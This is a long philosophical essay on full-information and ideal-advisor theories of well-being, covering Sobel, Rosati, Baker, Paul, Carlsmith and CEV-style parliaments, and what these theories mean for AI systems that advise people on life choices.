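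Even if Lott and Hasselberger are right about friendship, it doesn't follow that an AI can't be a good advisor, because advice doesn't have to be mutual. Lonnie, a tourist with a stomach ache, can take a pharmacist's advice without wondering how her life is going. She may feel nothing for him either, but if she sells him the right remedy and warns him off milk, he has the help he came for. His mother loves him, yet she might make him worse by giving him warm milk.

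Darwall's theory supports this up to a point. If a person's good is what one should want for her insofar as one cares about her, an advisor could work out what that is without caring. But a con artist may know what is good for his victim as well as the victim's best friend does and still lack the friend's motive to act on it. Feeling matters to advice largely because it leads human advisors to act on what they know, even when nobody is checking and saying something else would be easier or more profitable.

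Caring also makes people notice things. In Darwall's account, caring for someone involves a readiness to attend to her as well as a wish about how her life turns out. A friend helping a woman with her CV notices that she hasn't mentioned her husband for a month. A designer could try to train a model to be as attentive, and it might become better at this than most friends are. But the designer can only test it on situations that someone has thought of. When a human friend meets a situation that nobody foresaw, we expect her affection to guide her, though it sometimes guides her badly. We don't know in advance whether a model's training will do as well in such a situation, and a long record of kind replies to ordinary messages is limited evidence about this.

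People want others to care about them as well as treat them well, and conduct alone can't supply that care. When a lonely man reads "I was worried about you", his comfort depends on believing that someone was worried. If nobody was, he has been treated well but told something false. This hardly affects whether the advice that follows is sound, but it is a reason for an AI advisor not to claim feelings it doesn't have. It is also a reason to doubt that such a system could replace the people who do worry about him, even if it gave better advice than any of them.

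Later AI systems may have feelings. Lott and Hasselberger limit their argument to existing systems, and they connect whether something can be a friend's equal with whether it has needs and interests of its own. A system that could really be glad or sorry about how its user's life went would probably have such interests too. Its user would then have to consider, as she does with every human advisor, whether it was thinking of her interests or its own.

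## Whether one advisor could judge every possible life

An ideal self who cared only about the actual person's good would still have to know which of the lives open to her was best. Suppose Clara, who is 22, could either enter an enclosed convent or train as a trial lawyer. As a nun, she would spend most of her days in silence and obey a superior, while as a lawyer she would argue for a living and seldom be alone. To say which life is better for Clara, her fully informed self has to know what each would be like for her.

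Rosati connects this requirement with people's common hope that they could choose well if they had enough information, all at once, about what it would be like to live each of their possible lives. She calls this imagined standpoint a "birds-eye point of view". Rosati and Sobel both argue that no version of a person could occupy it.

### Lives a person has to live

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable". One of his arguments, which crazy88 and Muehlhauser summarize, concerns experience. It runs roughly like this:

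1. An ideal self can rank all the lives open to a person only if she can assess each of them properly.
2. Some lives can be assessed only by someone who has experienced them.
3. Experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.
4. So, unless something can undo this effect, no single ideal self can rank them all.

The claim about experience applies only to some lives. Clara can know that she would rather not spend 40 years in a dungeon without having done it. But she could read every book about monastic life and still not know what it would be like for her to sing with the nuns each morning after more than ten years in the convent. An objective theorist might reply that this hardly matters, because we can tell whether a life contains friendship or achievement without living it. A full-information theorist can't easily say the same, because her theory has required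 vivid acquaintance with the options since Mill's competent judges.

The claim about bias is plausible too. After 30 years of looking for the weak point in everything people say, a lawyer may be unable to hear a psalm without looking for flaws in it. A nun who has grown used to silence may notice only the noise in a courtroom. Baker mentions an even simpler version of the problem, which is that a fully informed agent couldn't know what it was like to be surprised or to have a novel experience, so she wouldn't be fully informed. If Clara could also become an explorer, much of the appeal of that life would lie in not knowing what she would find.

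This argument is a problem for Sobel's own later work. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) mostly sets the problem aside, but he says in a footnote that constructing a person's good from her preferences is plausible only if a suitable idealized perspective exists. His later reply to Enoch relies on a "perfect forecast" of each option. That reply gives a good reason for wanting a judge who knows what every life would be like, but it doesn't show that there could be one.

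### Living, forgetting and remembering

Sobel considers what he takes to be the most plausible way for an ideal self to get the experience she needs, which philosophers call the amnesia model. She lives one life and is then made to forget it, so that it doesn't affect how she experiences the next. When she has lived them all, she gets all her memories back and judges the lives.

Forgetting the events of a life might not be enough. Even if Clara forgot every day she spent in court, she might still interrupt people, and she would take that habit into the convent. A commenter on crazy88's post suggested using several copies of the person at once, so that no life could affect another. Nobody would then have to forget anything. But for one judge to compare the lives, somebody still has to combine the copies' memories at the end, and Sobel's first objection concerns that step.

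He argues that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. Suppose Clara the nun loved her life because she believed God had called her to it. The final Clara remembers this love, but she also remembers many lives in which she did not believe this. She may remember the nun's contentment accurately without sharing it, the way an adult remembers being devoted to an imaginary friend. If she then ranks the convent low, her ranking may reflect her final standpoint rather than how good the convent was for the nun.

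Ordinary memory gives some reason to be less pessimistic. A man of 50 can remember how happy he was in a tree house at the age of eight and judge that it was a good summer, even though he no longer wants to play in one. He can do this because he remembers how he felt as a boy and doesn't judge the summer by what he enjoys now. Perhaps the final Clara could be as fair to the nun. But her task is harder because, unlike the man, she has to settle a disagreement between two former selves about what matters. She has to decide how much a sense of being called by God adds to a life, and the nun and the lawyer would give very different answers.

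Each Clara could instead rate her life while living it, so that nobody had to judge it from memory. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends a similar view. It argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while actually leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. It also concludes that a person's preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her. That may well be right, but it abandons the ideal advisor, whose role was to have such preferences. We would also need some way of telling whether the nun's eight out of ten is as good as the lawyer's.

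Sobel's other objection is that the amnesia process might drive the ideal self insane. She would have to recover the memories of an enormous number of lives, some of them terrible, and could hardly give sensible advice if she went mad. A theorist can require that she stay sane. But crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that perhaps any self similar enough to Clara to set the standard for her good would go mad, in which case nobody meets the requirement. It is much easier to imagine a mind that could take in ten thousand lives calmly than to imagine that this mind is Clara's. The less it resembles hers, the more force Rosati's complaint about alien ideal selves has.

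A theorist could avoid the need for amnesia by consulting many versions of Clara, each of whom has lived one life. But the theorist would then need a way to settle disagreements between them, and, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser concede, none of them could compare her own life with all the others.

### A judge with no character

Rosati has a second argument, which applies even if the process works and the ideal self can appreciate every life as fully as the person who lives it. Norlin explains it by comparing two kinds of choice. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream can taste both and see which she likes, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change her tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully,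 a normal person must already be a certain sort of person.

Suppose one life can be fully appreciated only by someone sympathetic, and another only by someone obtuse. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would need to be sympathetic enough for one and obtuse enough for the other. Rosati thinks this advisor would have to adapt so completely to each life that she had no independent personality left, and so no basis for preferring either life. If she kept a personality of her own, she would favour the life that suited it and fail to appreciate the other. Rosati concludes that the idea of an ideal advisor is incoherent.

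Sobel's worry is about memory, since he doubts that an ideal self could combine all the necessary experience without distorting it. Rosati, by contrast, thinks that an ideal self who did so perfectly would be unable to choose.

Norlin doesn't think Rosati has shown such a being to be impossible. In the end, he says, she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Some people also partly resemble the advisor she describes. A good actor can play a saint and then a brute, understand each from the inside, and still have firm opinions about which of them he would rather be. Rosati could answer that the actor never fully appreciates the brute's life, because part of him is always the actor. That seems true, but it raises the question of how much appreciation a good judge needs.

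Rosati's argument also seems to apply to only some choices between lives. A judge with no character of her own could still notice that one life is full of pain and that everyone who lives it hates it. But she would have no way to choose between lives that people love living, such as Clara's two.

Perhaps the advisor should report that neither life is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger 2026) illustrates this with a choice between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the value of pursuing truth. According to Chang, a person facing such options can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Clara's two lives may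 be on a par, but the advisor could judge that they are only if she saw what was valuable in each. If she has no preference because she has no character, she hasn't reached any verdict about the lives.

A theorist could also let the ideal self keep Clara's present character. The ideal self would somehow learn what both lives were like, then judge them as the 22-year-old Clara would. She would have preferences, but they would be those of the present Clara, whom either life would change.

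### An advisor who knows what she will do

Sobel and Rosati doubt that an ideal self could have all the information and use it to compare lives. Baker's puzzle about the all-knowing advisor concerns what the information would do to her own deliberation. In full, his argument has three premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
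2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about at least one possible act.
3. An all-knowing agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and all-knowing. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan used a similar argument against the idea of an all-knowing and all-powerful God.

The first premise is too strong, and Baker revises it twice. If Clara thinks the matter over and decides to study law, she knows that she will apply to law school. Her knowledge comes from her deliberation, so it can't have made the deliberation pointless. The premise should therefore cover only knowledge that comes from elsewhere, such as a brain scan or an oracle. It must also require certainty. A writer may know from long experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline, yet it still makes sense for her to think about whether to finish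 it, because this time the thinking might strengthen her resolve. An all-knowing agent would have the required certainty, so the conclusion still follows.

The philosopher David Hunt objected that an earlier argument of this kind treats what will happen as if it had to happen. Clara will choose law, but that doesn't mean she couldn't choose the convent, so why should a rational agent reason as though she couldn't? Baker replies that, given fairly weak assumptions about how rational intentions and beliefs constrain each other, a perfectly rational and all-knowing agent would have to reason like a fatalist.

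Baker thinks that theories like Smith's can't avoid this problem by letting the ideal agent know only the relevant facts and leaving out her own future. These theories explain a person's reasons by what the ideal agent would choose or advise, so they can't define the relevant facts as the ones that bear on that person's reasons. Smith's early work instead counts a fact as relevant if knowing it would affect what the person was disposed to do. By that test, the fact that she will do something may well be relevant, because knowing it can make her insensitive to every other consideration. Baker's general point is that some procedures, once perfected, block others.

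Baker leaves open whether the argument applies to Railton's account of personal good, saying only that he suspects it is a problem for some narrower theories and not others. Railton's looks like one of the safer ones, because his ideal self has to want something for the actual self, and people can want things without deliberating. A woman who is certain that her brother will marry badly can go on wanting him not to. But if an ideal self had to reason about what to want for Clara, and already knew from another source what she would end up wanting, Baker's puzzle might still arise.

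An AI advisor avoids the puzzle because it needn't predict its own behaviour, but the argument also applies to the person it advises. Suppose an AI tells Clara she will choose law. If she were certain it was right, she might see no point in thinking further. But an AI trained on her past can at most show that she will probably choose law, which leaves her in the same position as the writer without a deadline. An advisor that makes such predictions should therefore tell her how often they are wrong, so that she doesn't treat her decision as already made.

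### Reporting on a life without living it

Sobel's argument is also much weaker against an AI that only reports what lives are like, because such a system doesn't have to live them. It can collect accounts from hundreds of nuns and hundreds of lawyers. Reading the nuns' accounts won't make it worse at understanding the lawyers', so it doesn't need to forget one set before reading the other.

It also doesn't matter much if the system has no character of its own, since a preference for silence, for example, would be a defect in an advisor comparing life in a convent with life in a courtroom. But the system still needs a standard for the comparison. That standard would presumably come from Clara, and her standards would change with the life she chose.

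The philosopher L. A. Paul calls choices of this kind transformative. As Villiger explains, they involve two sorts of change. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it is of a new kind for her and teaches her what that kind of experience is like. Paul holds that, with some exceptions, she can learn the subjective value of such an experience, the value of living it, only by having it. An experience transforms someone personally if it changes what she values. The standard example is becoming a parent. No one knows beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and a woman who loved parties may come to prefer staying at home with her child.

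This is a problem for the usual account of rational choice, according to which a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Someone who has never had a child can't assign a value to having one. She also doesn't know whether to judge the outcomes by the values she has now or by those she would have after becoming a parent.

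Some philosophers suggest that a woman deciding whether to have a child should ask people who already have children. An AI could consult far more parents than any individual could, and it could give more weight to those who resembled her before they had children. Villiger argues that this wouldn't make her choice rational, even if the AI had no biases and drew correct conclusions from the available data.

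Part of the problem is the data, because economists and philosophers often express value as a number on a scale with no natural zero or fixed unit. If a former novice says that the convent was worth 40 to her, Clara learns as little as she would from hearing that it is 40 degrees outside without knowing whether the speaker means Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit because we know the freezing and boiling points of water on both scales. Clara would likewise need two outcomes whose values she could match between the novice's scale and her own, and Villiger doubts that any are available.

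It is easier to ask people how much they like their lives, on a scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". But the steps may not be equal, people may understand the words differently, and liking isn't all that makes a life valuable. Inferring preferences from behaviour, as film recommendation services do, doesn't help either. People who enter convents or have children didn't know in advance which choice was best for them, so their choices don't reveal what was best.

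These are good reasons not to trust precise scores, but testimony can still be useful. If 95 out of 100 women like Clara had left the convent within a year and said they had been miserable, she wouldn't need to know exactly how far "unliked" is from "extremely unliked". Villiger himself says that ordinary people can choose rationally with some ignorance and approximation, since otherwise hardly anyone could. The difficulty is greatest when most people report being fairly happy with either choice, as may well be the case with having children.

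### Whose values the prediction uses

Paul also objects that other people's reports would give the values of an average member of some group, so a person who relied on them would be making one of the most personal decisions of her life by a standard that wasn't her own. Villiger considers whether a more personal AI would help. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor" for patients who can no longer say which treatment they want. It would estimate a patient's preference from her emails and social media posts, along with data about other people. A similar system might estimate how much a woman would value being a parent.

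Villiger argues that an AI system couldn't predict from a person's own data alone how much she would value parenthood. It might find that she watches many videos of babies, but it couldn't predict anything from that without a generalization, such as that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more. This generalization comes from other people, and her data only help to place her in a narrower group. The system could instead generalize from her own past, as it would if it predicted that she would choose vanilla ice cream over strawberry because she always had. But nothing in her past is close enough to having a child, because if it were, having one wouldn't be transformative. So the prediction rests either on other people's experience of parenthood or on her own values about something else, and the two might lead to different predictions.

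The argument is right about how such systems work, but it is less clear why this should bother her. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller also relies on how it affected other people, and nobody minds. A good record would give her a reason to believe the system, as it did with the tactless woman's messages, but here the record is much harder to check, because she can report how she feels about the life she chose but not how she would have felt about the one she gave up.

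Villiger also supposes that the predictions are accurate. Even then, a woman might feel that the mother she would become was a stranger. One suggestion is to train a language model on her personal data to create a "digital twin", change it to reflect the effects of parenthood, and let her talk to it. Villiger notes that an accurate twin is far from feasible, especially since the effect of parenthood on her would depend on which child she had. He also sees no reason why she would learn more from a program that imitates a parent than from an actual parent who used to be like her.

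A perfect twin would create a different problem, because a computer that simulated Clara's 40 years in the convent in enough detail to capture what they were like might create someone who lived through them. In the discussion of crazy88's post, Yudkowsky says that an AI's model of possible lives should be abstract, so that it doesn't accidentally create people while deciding whether they should exist. He admits he has no good idea how to model conscious experience accurately without producing any, and compares it to modelling how things get wet without modelling water. Sobel's amnesia model would be a very bad design for a machine for the same reason, since the machine might have to put thousands of Claras through bad lives in order to advise one of them against those lives.

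### Judging a future life by present values

Better predictions wouldn't remove the last difficulty, which is how much weight to give a person's present and future values. Suppose that an AI could predict exactly how Clara would rate each life at different times, on one common scale from 0 to 10:

| Who is rating | The convent | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Clara at 22 | 3 | 6 |
| Clara after ten years as a nun | 9 | 2 |
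| Clara after ten years as a lawyer | 1 | 8 |

If her present ratings decide the matter, she should study law. If each life counts for as much as she would value it while living it, as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests, the convent scores higher, nine to eight. Both answers rest on the same predictions, and further predictions would not settle which rule she should follow. Villiger concludes that the choice of rule is a normative question, which AI cannot answer, so the rational choice remains undetermined. An AI could state an opinion on that question, as a philosopher could, but it would then be arguing for a view rather than predicting her future.

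Yudkowsky proposes that, in such cases, an AI should model how a person's present values judge the future life, including how they regard having new desires and satisfying them. He denies that a person's judgement after living a life is always correct. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but an AI that predicted this should not treat the strength of that future craving as a reason to give him heroin now.

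This is subtler than using the top row of the table. Clara may have given the convent a three because she was imagining how silence feels to her now. If the AI tells her that after a few years she would probably come to love it, she might raise her rating to seven, because she values contentment and has nothing against becoming a quieter person. If it told her she would come to love heroin, she wouldn't raise her rating of heroin. She can use her present values to accept some changes in what she wants and reject others. A designer can test this part of the model to some extent by describing a change to her and seeing whether she responds as the AI predicted.

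Someone who thinks a life should count for as much as the person living it values it could reply that heroin is a poor counterexample, because an addict may crave the next dose and hate his life. That is a fair point about most addicts, but a drug that left people thoroughly pleased with their addiction would still be a problem for this view, and Yudkowsky's advisor could recommend against taking it.

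The advisor depends on the person's present values, which may themselves be the problem. Suppose that Clara grew up in a family that considered ambition shameful in a woman. When the AI tells her that she would come to love winning cases, she may react as she did to the heroin and think that the law would corrupt her. The lawyer she might have become would say that she had escaped a prejudice. Correcting Clara's factual mistakes may not help, because she could be right about everything that lawyers do and still find it unbecoming. Yudkowsky says that his suggestion moves the difficulty into another problem more than it answers Sobel. That problem is how to build a model that cares about a person's future selves as she does without simply adopting their desires.

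Clara doesn't have to rely on predictions alone. An AI might suggest that she spend a month as a guest at the convent and another watching court trials. This would give her some experience of both lives, probably without making either harder for her to appreciate. She won't learn from a month of silence what 20 years of it would do to her, but she may learn more than she would from another hundred testimonies. No one can try out having a child this way. A sensible advisor could tell a woman how parents like her have fared and how they say it changed them. If she then asked how much the wishes of the mother she might become should count now, the advisor should make clear that its answer was not a prediction.

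## Which idealized self should be heard

The same person may have many fully informed versions, and nothing guarantees that they would all want the same life for that person. Most of the arguments so far have treated the ideal self as a single figure, though one who might be alien, indifferent or unable to compare lives. The bird's-eye view that Rosati (1995) describes also seems to belong to a single observer.

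Velleman discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is weighing the pros and cons of a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, the process in which a person confronts his desires with the relevant facts. This question might have several answers. Suppose that the professor is 40, that his closest friends live near Harvard, and that Los Angeles is offering him the large laboratory he has always wanted.

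### How one person comes to have many ideal selves

People's values change as they age, so ideal selves developed from the same person at different ages may have different values too. An ideal self developed from the professor at 30 might want him to take the laboratory, while one developed from him at 60 might want him to stay near his friends. Both know everything, so the younger one can foresee exactly how lonely the 60-year-old will be in Los Angeles, but it might still think the laboratory is worth it. This is Sobel's "too many voices" objection, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser report it.

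A theorist could respond in three ways to the worry that a person's idealized selves at different times would disagree. She could pick one moment and idealize the person as he is then, but the choice of moment seems ad hoc. She could combine the verdicts, but she would then have to say how much of one self's satisfaction makes up for another's disappointment. Or she could claim that all of a person's ideal selves agree, which seems unlikely and would need a serious defence.

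The present is the most natural moment to pick, because the professor is deciding now, and it is less arbitrary than his 53rd birthday. But then what is best for him over his whole life could change whenever his values did, even if he had made no mistake before and learned nothing new. Yudkowsky was not worried by the objection, and wrote in a comment on the post that there are never too many voices, only as many as the available hardware can model. That is reasonable for someone who wants a sample of opinions, but they still have to turn those opinions into advice if the selves disagree.

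Even for the professor at 40, the result may depend on how he learns the facts. Brandt wanted people to represent the facts in an "ideally vivid" way, and Loeb quotes his summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Neither phrase specifies how the facts should be presented. The professor could learn about traffic in Los Angeles from a table of journey times, from a film, or by sitting behind a lorry for 90 minutes. None of these would mislead him about any fact, but the lorry would probably put him off most. It isn't obviously the best way to learn, since it makes one bad journey vivid while the table covers all of them. If he saw photographs of the laboratory but only a list of his friends' names, his desires would lean towards the laboratory even though he had learned nothing false.

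A theorist could require the idealized self to receive every fact in every medium, but the facts would still have to come in some order, and that order can matter a great deal. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so he moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might have read Seneca ten years later and found him dull.

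Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns its readers into egoists shows how such an effect could last. Suppose there is also a memoir that turns its readers into devoted public servants. Full information includes the contents of both books. If readers of the novel find the memoir sentimental, and readers of the memoir find the novel shallow, the professor will end up an egoist or a public servant depending on which he reads first. Many effects of order wear off, as when a juror who hears the prosecution first reconsiders after hearing the defence. But each of these books changes the standards by which its reader judges the other, so reconsidering may not help.

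Finally, there is more than one way to improve somebody. We could give the professor a century to think alone, or we could make a hundred copies of him and have them argue. We could strengthen his imagination, his empathy or his self-control. Each of these sounds like an improvement, but we have little reason to expect them all to produce a man with the same priorities.

Carlsmith explains why this problem is deeper for people than for some imaginary machines. Clippy is a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a special slot. They can make Clippy smarter and better informed without changing the slot, so it is clear what an improved Clippy should want. Anyone can also learn Clippy's values by reading the slot, without consulting an ideal Clippy. Human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate slot for values, and on an ideal advisor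 theory a person's values are whatever the idealization produces. A theorist therefore can't choose an idealization procedure by checking that it leaves the person's values unchanged.

### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith first asks whether some idealization procedure is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. Full information is the most promising candidate. Someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world, so they can't justify putting off a decision to wait for more information.

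But the professor may know everything about the laboratory and his friends and still want both. On the views Carlsmith is discussing, facts about the world can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake, so learning all the facts wouldn't determine it either. The procedure therefore needs further rules about how many of his particular convictions he should give up for the sake of a simple general principle, and whether he should think calmly or passionately.

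One suggestion, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Nick Beckstead, is to borrow the standards that work in subjects with right answers, such as physics. On this approach, if simple theories in physics tend to be true, we should prefer simple principles in ethics. Carlsmith questions this with an argument much like Enoch's. Simplicity is useful in physics if it leads people to the truth, but on a value-making theory there is no independent truth about value to find.

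The professor could supply the missing rules himself. If he trusts his calm judgements more than his passionate ones, his ideal self should be calm. CEV partly works like this, because it considers the people we wish we were. Letting a person set the rules seems to suit a theory that bases his good on his own attitudes, but Carlsmith finds several difficulties with it.

The professor may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about where to live. Telling him to use the method he favours would then be like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by vote. The method he favours may also vary with irrelevant factors, such as the weather or what he had for breakfast.

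It is also unclear why a person's views about method should overrule his other attitudes. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a man wants a co-worker to suffer but also wants to be rid of that desire. Most idealizers would say his ideal self lacks the cruel desire. But the second desire doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. We may well side with the kinder desire because it is kinder, but then we are relying on our own judgement.

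The professor also could never be wrong about how to idealize himself, though he could be wrong about everything else. In practice, people judge methods by their results. If a method of reflection he had always trusted told him that friendship was worthless, he might sensibly conclude that the method was flawed. Other people might favour a method that fixed their beliefs early and kept them from learning anything that could upset those beliefs.

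Carlsmith's last option lets the person's idealized attitudes pick the procedure, but we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. The same circularity affects the reply that these people wouldn't favour such a method if they were better informed. It also isn't enough for an ideal self to approve of the process that made him, since the novel's egoist readers approve of theirs too.

Adding checks only postpones the problem. Suppose ten copies of the professor think for a thousand years, and may take each step only after ten more copies have thought about it for a thousand years and approved it. One could always ask for a hundred copies, a million years, or another layer of supervisors. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. An ordinary inquiry can stop when further checking isn't worth the effort, because the truth doesn't depend on where it stops. But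 under an ideal advisor theory, the stopping point helps determine what is good for the professor.

Carlsmith allows that ideal selves may still be useful. Most reasonable procedures may give similar results, and even if they don't, they may agree about a good deal. He doubts that many of his plausible ideal selves would want him to eat as many bricks as he could, so doing that would be a mistake whichever of them he consulted. Similarly, some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. The professor's choice is a borderline case, like a man with thinning hair, because a sensible version of the professor could want either job.

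### A parliament of ideal selves

If there is no way to pick out one ideal self, perhaps all of them could have a say. crazy88 and Muehlhauser propose this for personal CEV, following an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in his life and along different paths. It would appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote on his choices and trade with one another.

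Whether this gives the professor an answer depends on how the parliament works. Suppose that it has three members, and that he has a third option, which is to visit Los Angeles for a year and keep his job at Harvard. Each member rates the options from 0 to 10:

| Ideal self developed from the professor at | Los Angeles | Harvard | One-year visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
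| 60 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

If every member's ratings count equally, the totals are 17 for Los Angeles, 16 for Harvard and 18 for the visit, so the parliament recommends the visit. If the youngest member's ratings count double, the totals are 27, 18 and 23, and Los Angeles wins. If the oldest member's ratings count double, the totals are 18, 25 and 24, and Harvard wins.

Each weighting has some merit. The youngest member represents the ambition around which the professor has built his career, and the oldest represents the years in which he will live with the consequences. Someone might object that the professor is no longer 30, so his younger self should have no vote. Without that member, the totals are 7, 14 and 13, and Harvard wins again.

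Adding the ratings also assumes that a 6 means the same thing to every member. crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, arising within one person. If the 30-year-old rarely gives high numbers, we might have to double his ratings to make them comparable to the others'. This would look like a correction of units, but it would have the same effect as giving him two votes.

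One way to avoid this problem is to ignore how strongly the members feel. But if each votes for his favourite, the result is a three-way tie. If each gives two points to his first choice, one to his second and none to his last, the visit wins with four points, against three for Los Angeles and two for Harvard. So the parliament also needs a voting rule, and its members can't vote on the rule until they have one. Trading doesn't remove the difficulty. The youngest member might agree to stay at Harvard if the others let the professor start a company, but the terms he could get would depend on how many votes he had.

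A commenter on the post asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when nobody accepts it as the final way to settle disagreements between people. This is a serious objection to using a parliament to define the professor's good, because his good would then depend on somebody's choice of weights. But the parliament's proposers intend it only as a way for an AI to estimate what he values. They say they would know more about their own values if they knew the result of such a vote.

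An AI using the model this way could run the vote many times with different members, weights and rules. If nearly every version gave the same result, as would presumably happen with bricks, the exact weights would hardly matter. In the professor's case, the AI should tell him that the result depends on which of his selves he counts. He might find that more useful than a recommendation, since he may have thought he was only comparing two jobs.

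Choosing the members is also a problem, because some of a person's possible developments may end in madness. If most of them do, a parliament chosen at random would produce what crazy88 and Muehlhauser call "a vote by the mad". A designer could exclude the insane, but a test of sanity might exclude too many. A version of the professor who gave away everything he owned and went to live in a hermitage might seem mad to the version who runs a laboratory.

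### Letting the actual self choose

A 2022 proposal in the philosophy journal Synthese leaves the decision to the actual self. It includes two objections to a vote among ideal selves. First, hardly anyone could work out the result, let alone in time to act on it. Second, even if the professor knew the result, it might not move him, because his ideal selves could have supported the same option for incompatible reasons.

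According to the proposal, a person should do what one of his ideal selves would want him to do, the one he would choose to be if he could survey them all. That self acts as a trustee, like someone who manages money for a child and uses his own judgement about what would serve the child's interests rather than simply carrying out the child's wishes.

The main example is a woman called Greenie, who wants ordinary things such as health and close relationships and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her ideal selves might include a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York and an investor in green technology. They might also include a violent eco-terrorist who has devoted friends and finds her work deeply meaningful. A theorist who bases Greenie's good on Greenie's desires can't exclude the terrorist for being objectively wicked, because that would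 rely on a value that doesn't come from those desires. The theorist also can't simply choose the ideal self most like the present Greenie. Several might be equally like her, depending on which similarities count, and the reason for idealizing Greenie was that her present attitudes were unreliable.

That reason seems to count against the proposal too, since it leaves the final choice to the person whose ignorance made idealization necessary. But her ignorance can do little more harm at this stage, because every candidate is fully informed and reasons without error. None of them will mistake petrol for gin and advise her to drink it. If the candidates are equally good in that respect, she has no further expert to ask, and choosing for herself gives her some ownership of the life she leads.

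People already do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they don't want to become the person they would have to be to succeed in it. The professor might find that he admires the man who runs the laboratory but doesn't want to be him. The proposal can also explain how he could go wrong after choosing. If he accepts the job, sells his house and then starts living as the Harvard self would have advised, he isn't following any of his present ideal selves. The exception is if one of them would still choose Harvard given the sale and the broken promise.

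A parliament and a trustee would often give different advice. In the example above, the parliament with equal weights chose a compromise, and a larger one would probably outvote the terrorist. A trustee can recommend something wholehearted. This helps when a decision has no middle option, such as whether to have a child, but it also means the advice can be extreme. The proposal explicitly allows that Greenie might look at the terrorist and feel that she had found what she was looking for all along. On a theory like Railton's, that life could then be good for her but still morally wrong, and anyone helping her choose would have to care about both.

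The proposal also depends on there being a fact about which ideal self a person would choose, and it acknowledges that the problem would otherwise remain unsolved. There may not always be such a fact. If the professor met the laboratory director first, he might choose him and find the old man with many friends a little boring. But if he met the old man first, he might prefer him and think the director a rather hard man. Medium and order, which gave the professor so many ideal selves, could also affect his choice among them.

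### Changed values and lapses

Lang's Anchoring Problem is the form this problem takes for an AI advisor during a conversation. When a user contradicts what the system has recorded about her, the advisor can "chase the horizon" and adjust to the values she now expresses, or it can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with. An advisor that always chased the horizon would help her excuse every lapse, while one that always dropped anchor would keep reminding her of ideals she had outgrown.

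Lang's guest, the would-be vegetarian whose host offered her meat, might tell her advisor that vegetarianism isn't her ideal. The system has probably misread her if she says she never held the ideal, but she has probably changed if she says she no longer holds it. Lang thinks these cases are fairly easy to tell apart if the guest is honest and knows herself well. The hard cases involve akrasia, or weakness of will, in which someone acts against her own better judgement. The guest may still believe that eating meat is wrong but say otherwise, to the AI and perhaps to herself, because the belief has become inconvenient.

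To explain these cases, Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two sorts of conflict. A traveller with one day in a town may have to choose between a mountain walk and a concert. They compete for his time, but nothing about loving music counts against loving mountains. The vegetarian's conflict is between two points of view. From the one she endorses on reflection, the taste of meat is no reason at all to eat it, but from the other it is an excellent reason. She can't weigh one view against the other, because each leaves out what the other relies on.

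Lang recommends that the advisor normally support the view the user endorses on reflection, because the user has thought about it, is trying to live up to it, and often holds it for reasons tied to their history. But the user must be able to challenge this default, because new values often start out as the weaker point of view. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An advisor that always backed Huck's considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in.

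Lang tells the cases apart through the exchange of reasons between user and system, which he calls co-reasoning. The more sudden, important and unexplained a change seems, the more the user must say about it before the system revises its picture of her. She has to prove only that the new values really are hers now, not that they are correct.

Lang works through the case of a man who gives up utilitarianism after his advisor tells him to donate a large sum. The advisor might ask what he felt when he read the advice, what now seems wrong with the theory, and whether he has ever met a demand that at first seemed excessive. It should be wary if he moves straight from finding the theory hard to live by to declaring it too demanding. It would suggest a lapse if he felt he was betraying himself, and a real change if the old ideal felt like somebody else's. They might end up agreeing that he still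 believes in preventing serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice from him.

This is how a good friend might talk to him, and it seems better than either fixed policy, but it has several weaknesses. Lang acknowledges that guilt is an unreliable sign of a lapse, since Huck feels guilty while he is growing. The method also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. A fluent man can argue well for keeping his money, while someone whose values really have changed may only manage to say that the old ones feel wrong. Lang leaves it to later work to adapt the design for users who have little insight into themselves or can't manage long discussions. Finally, the reasons a language model gives for its suspicion may not be the ones that produced it.

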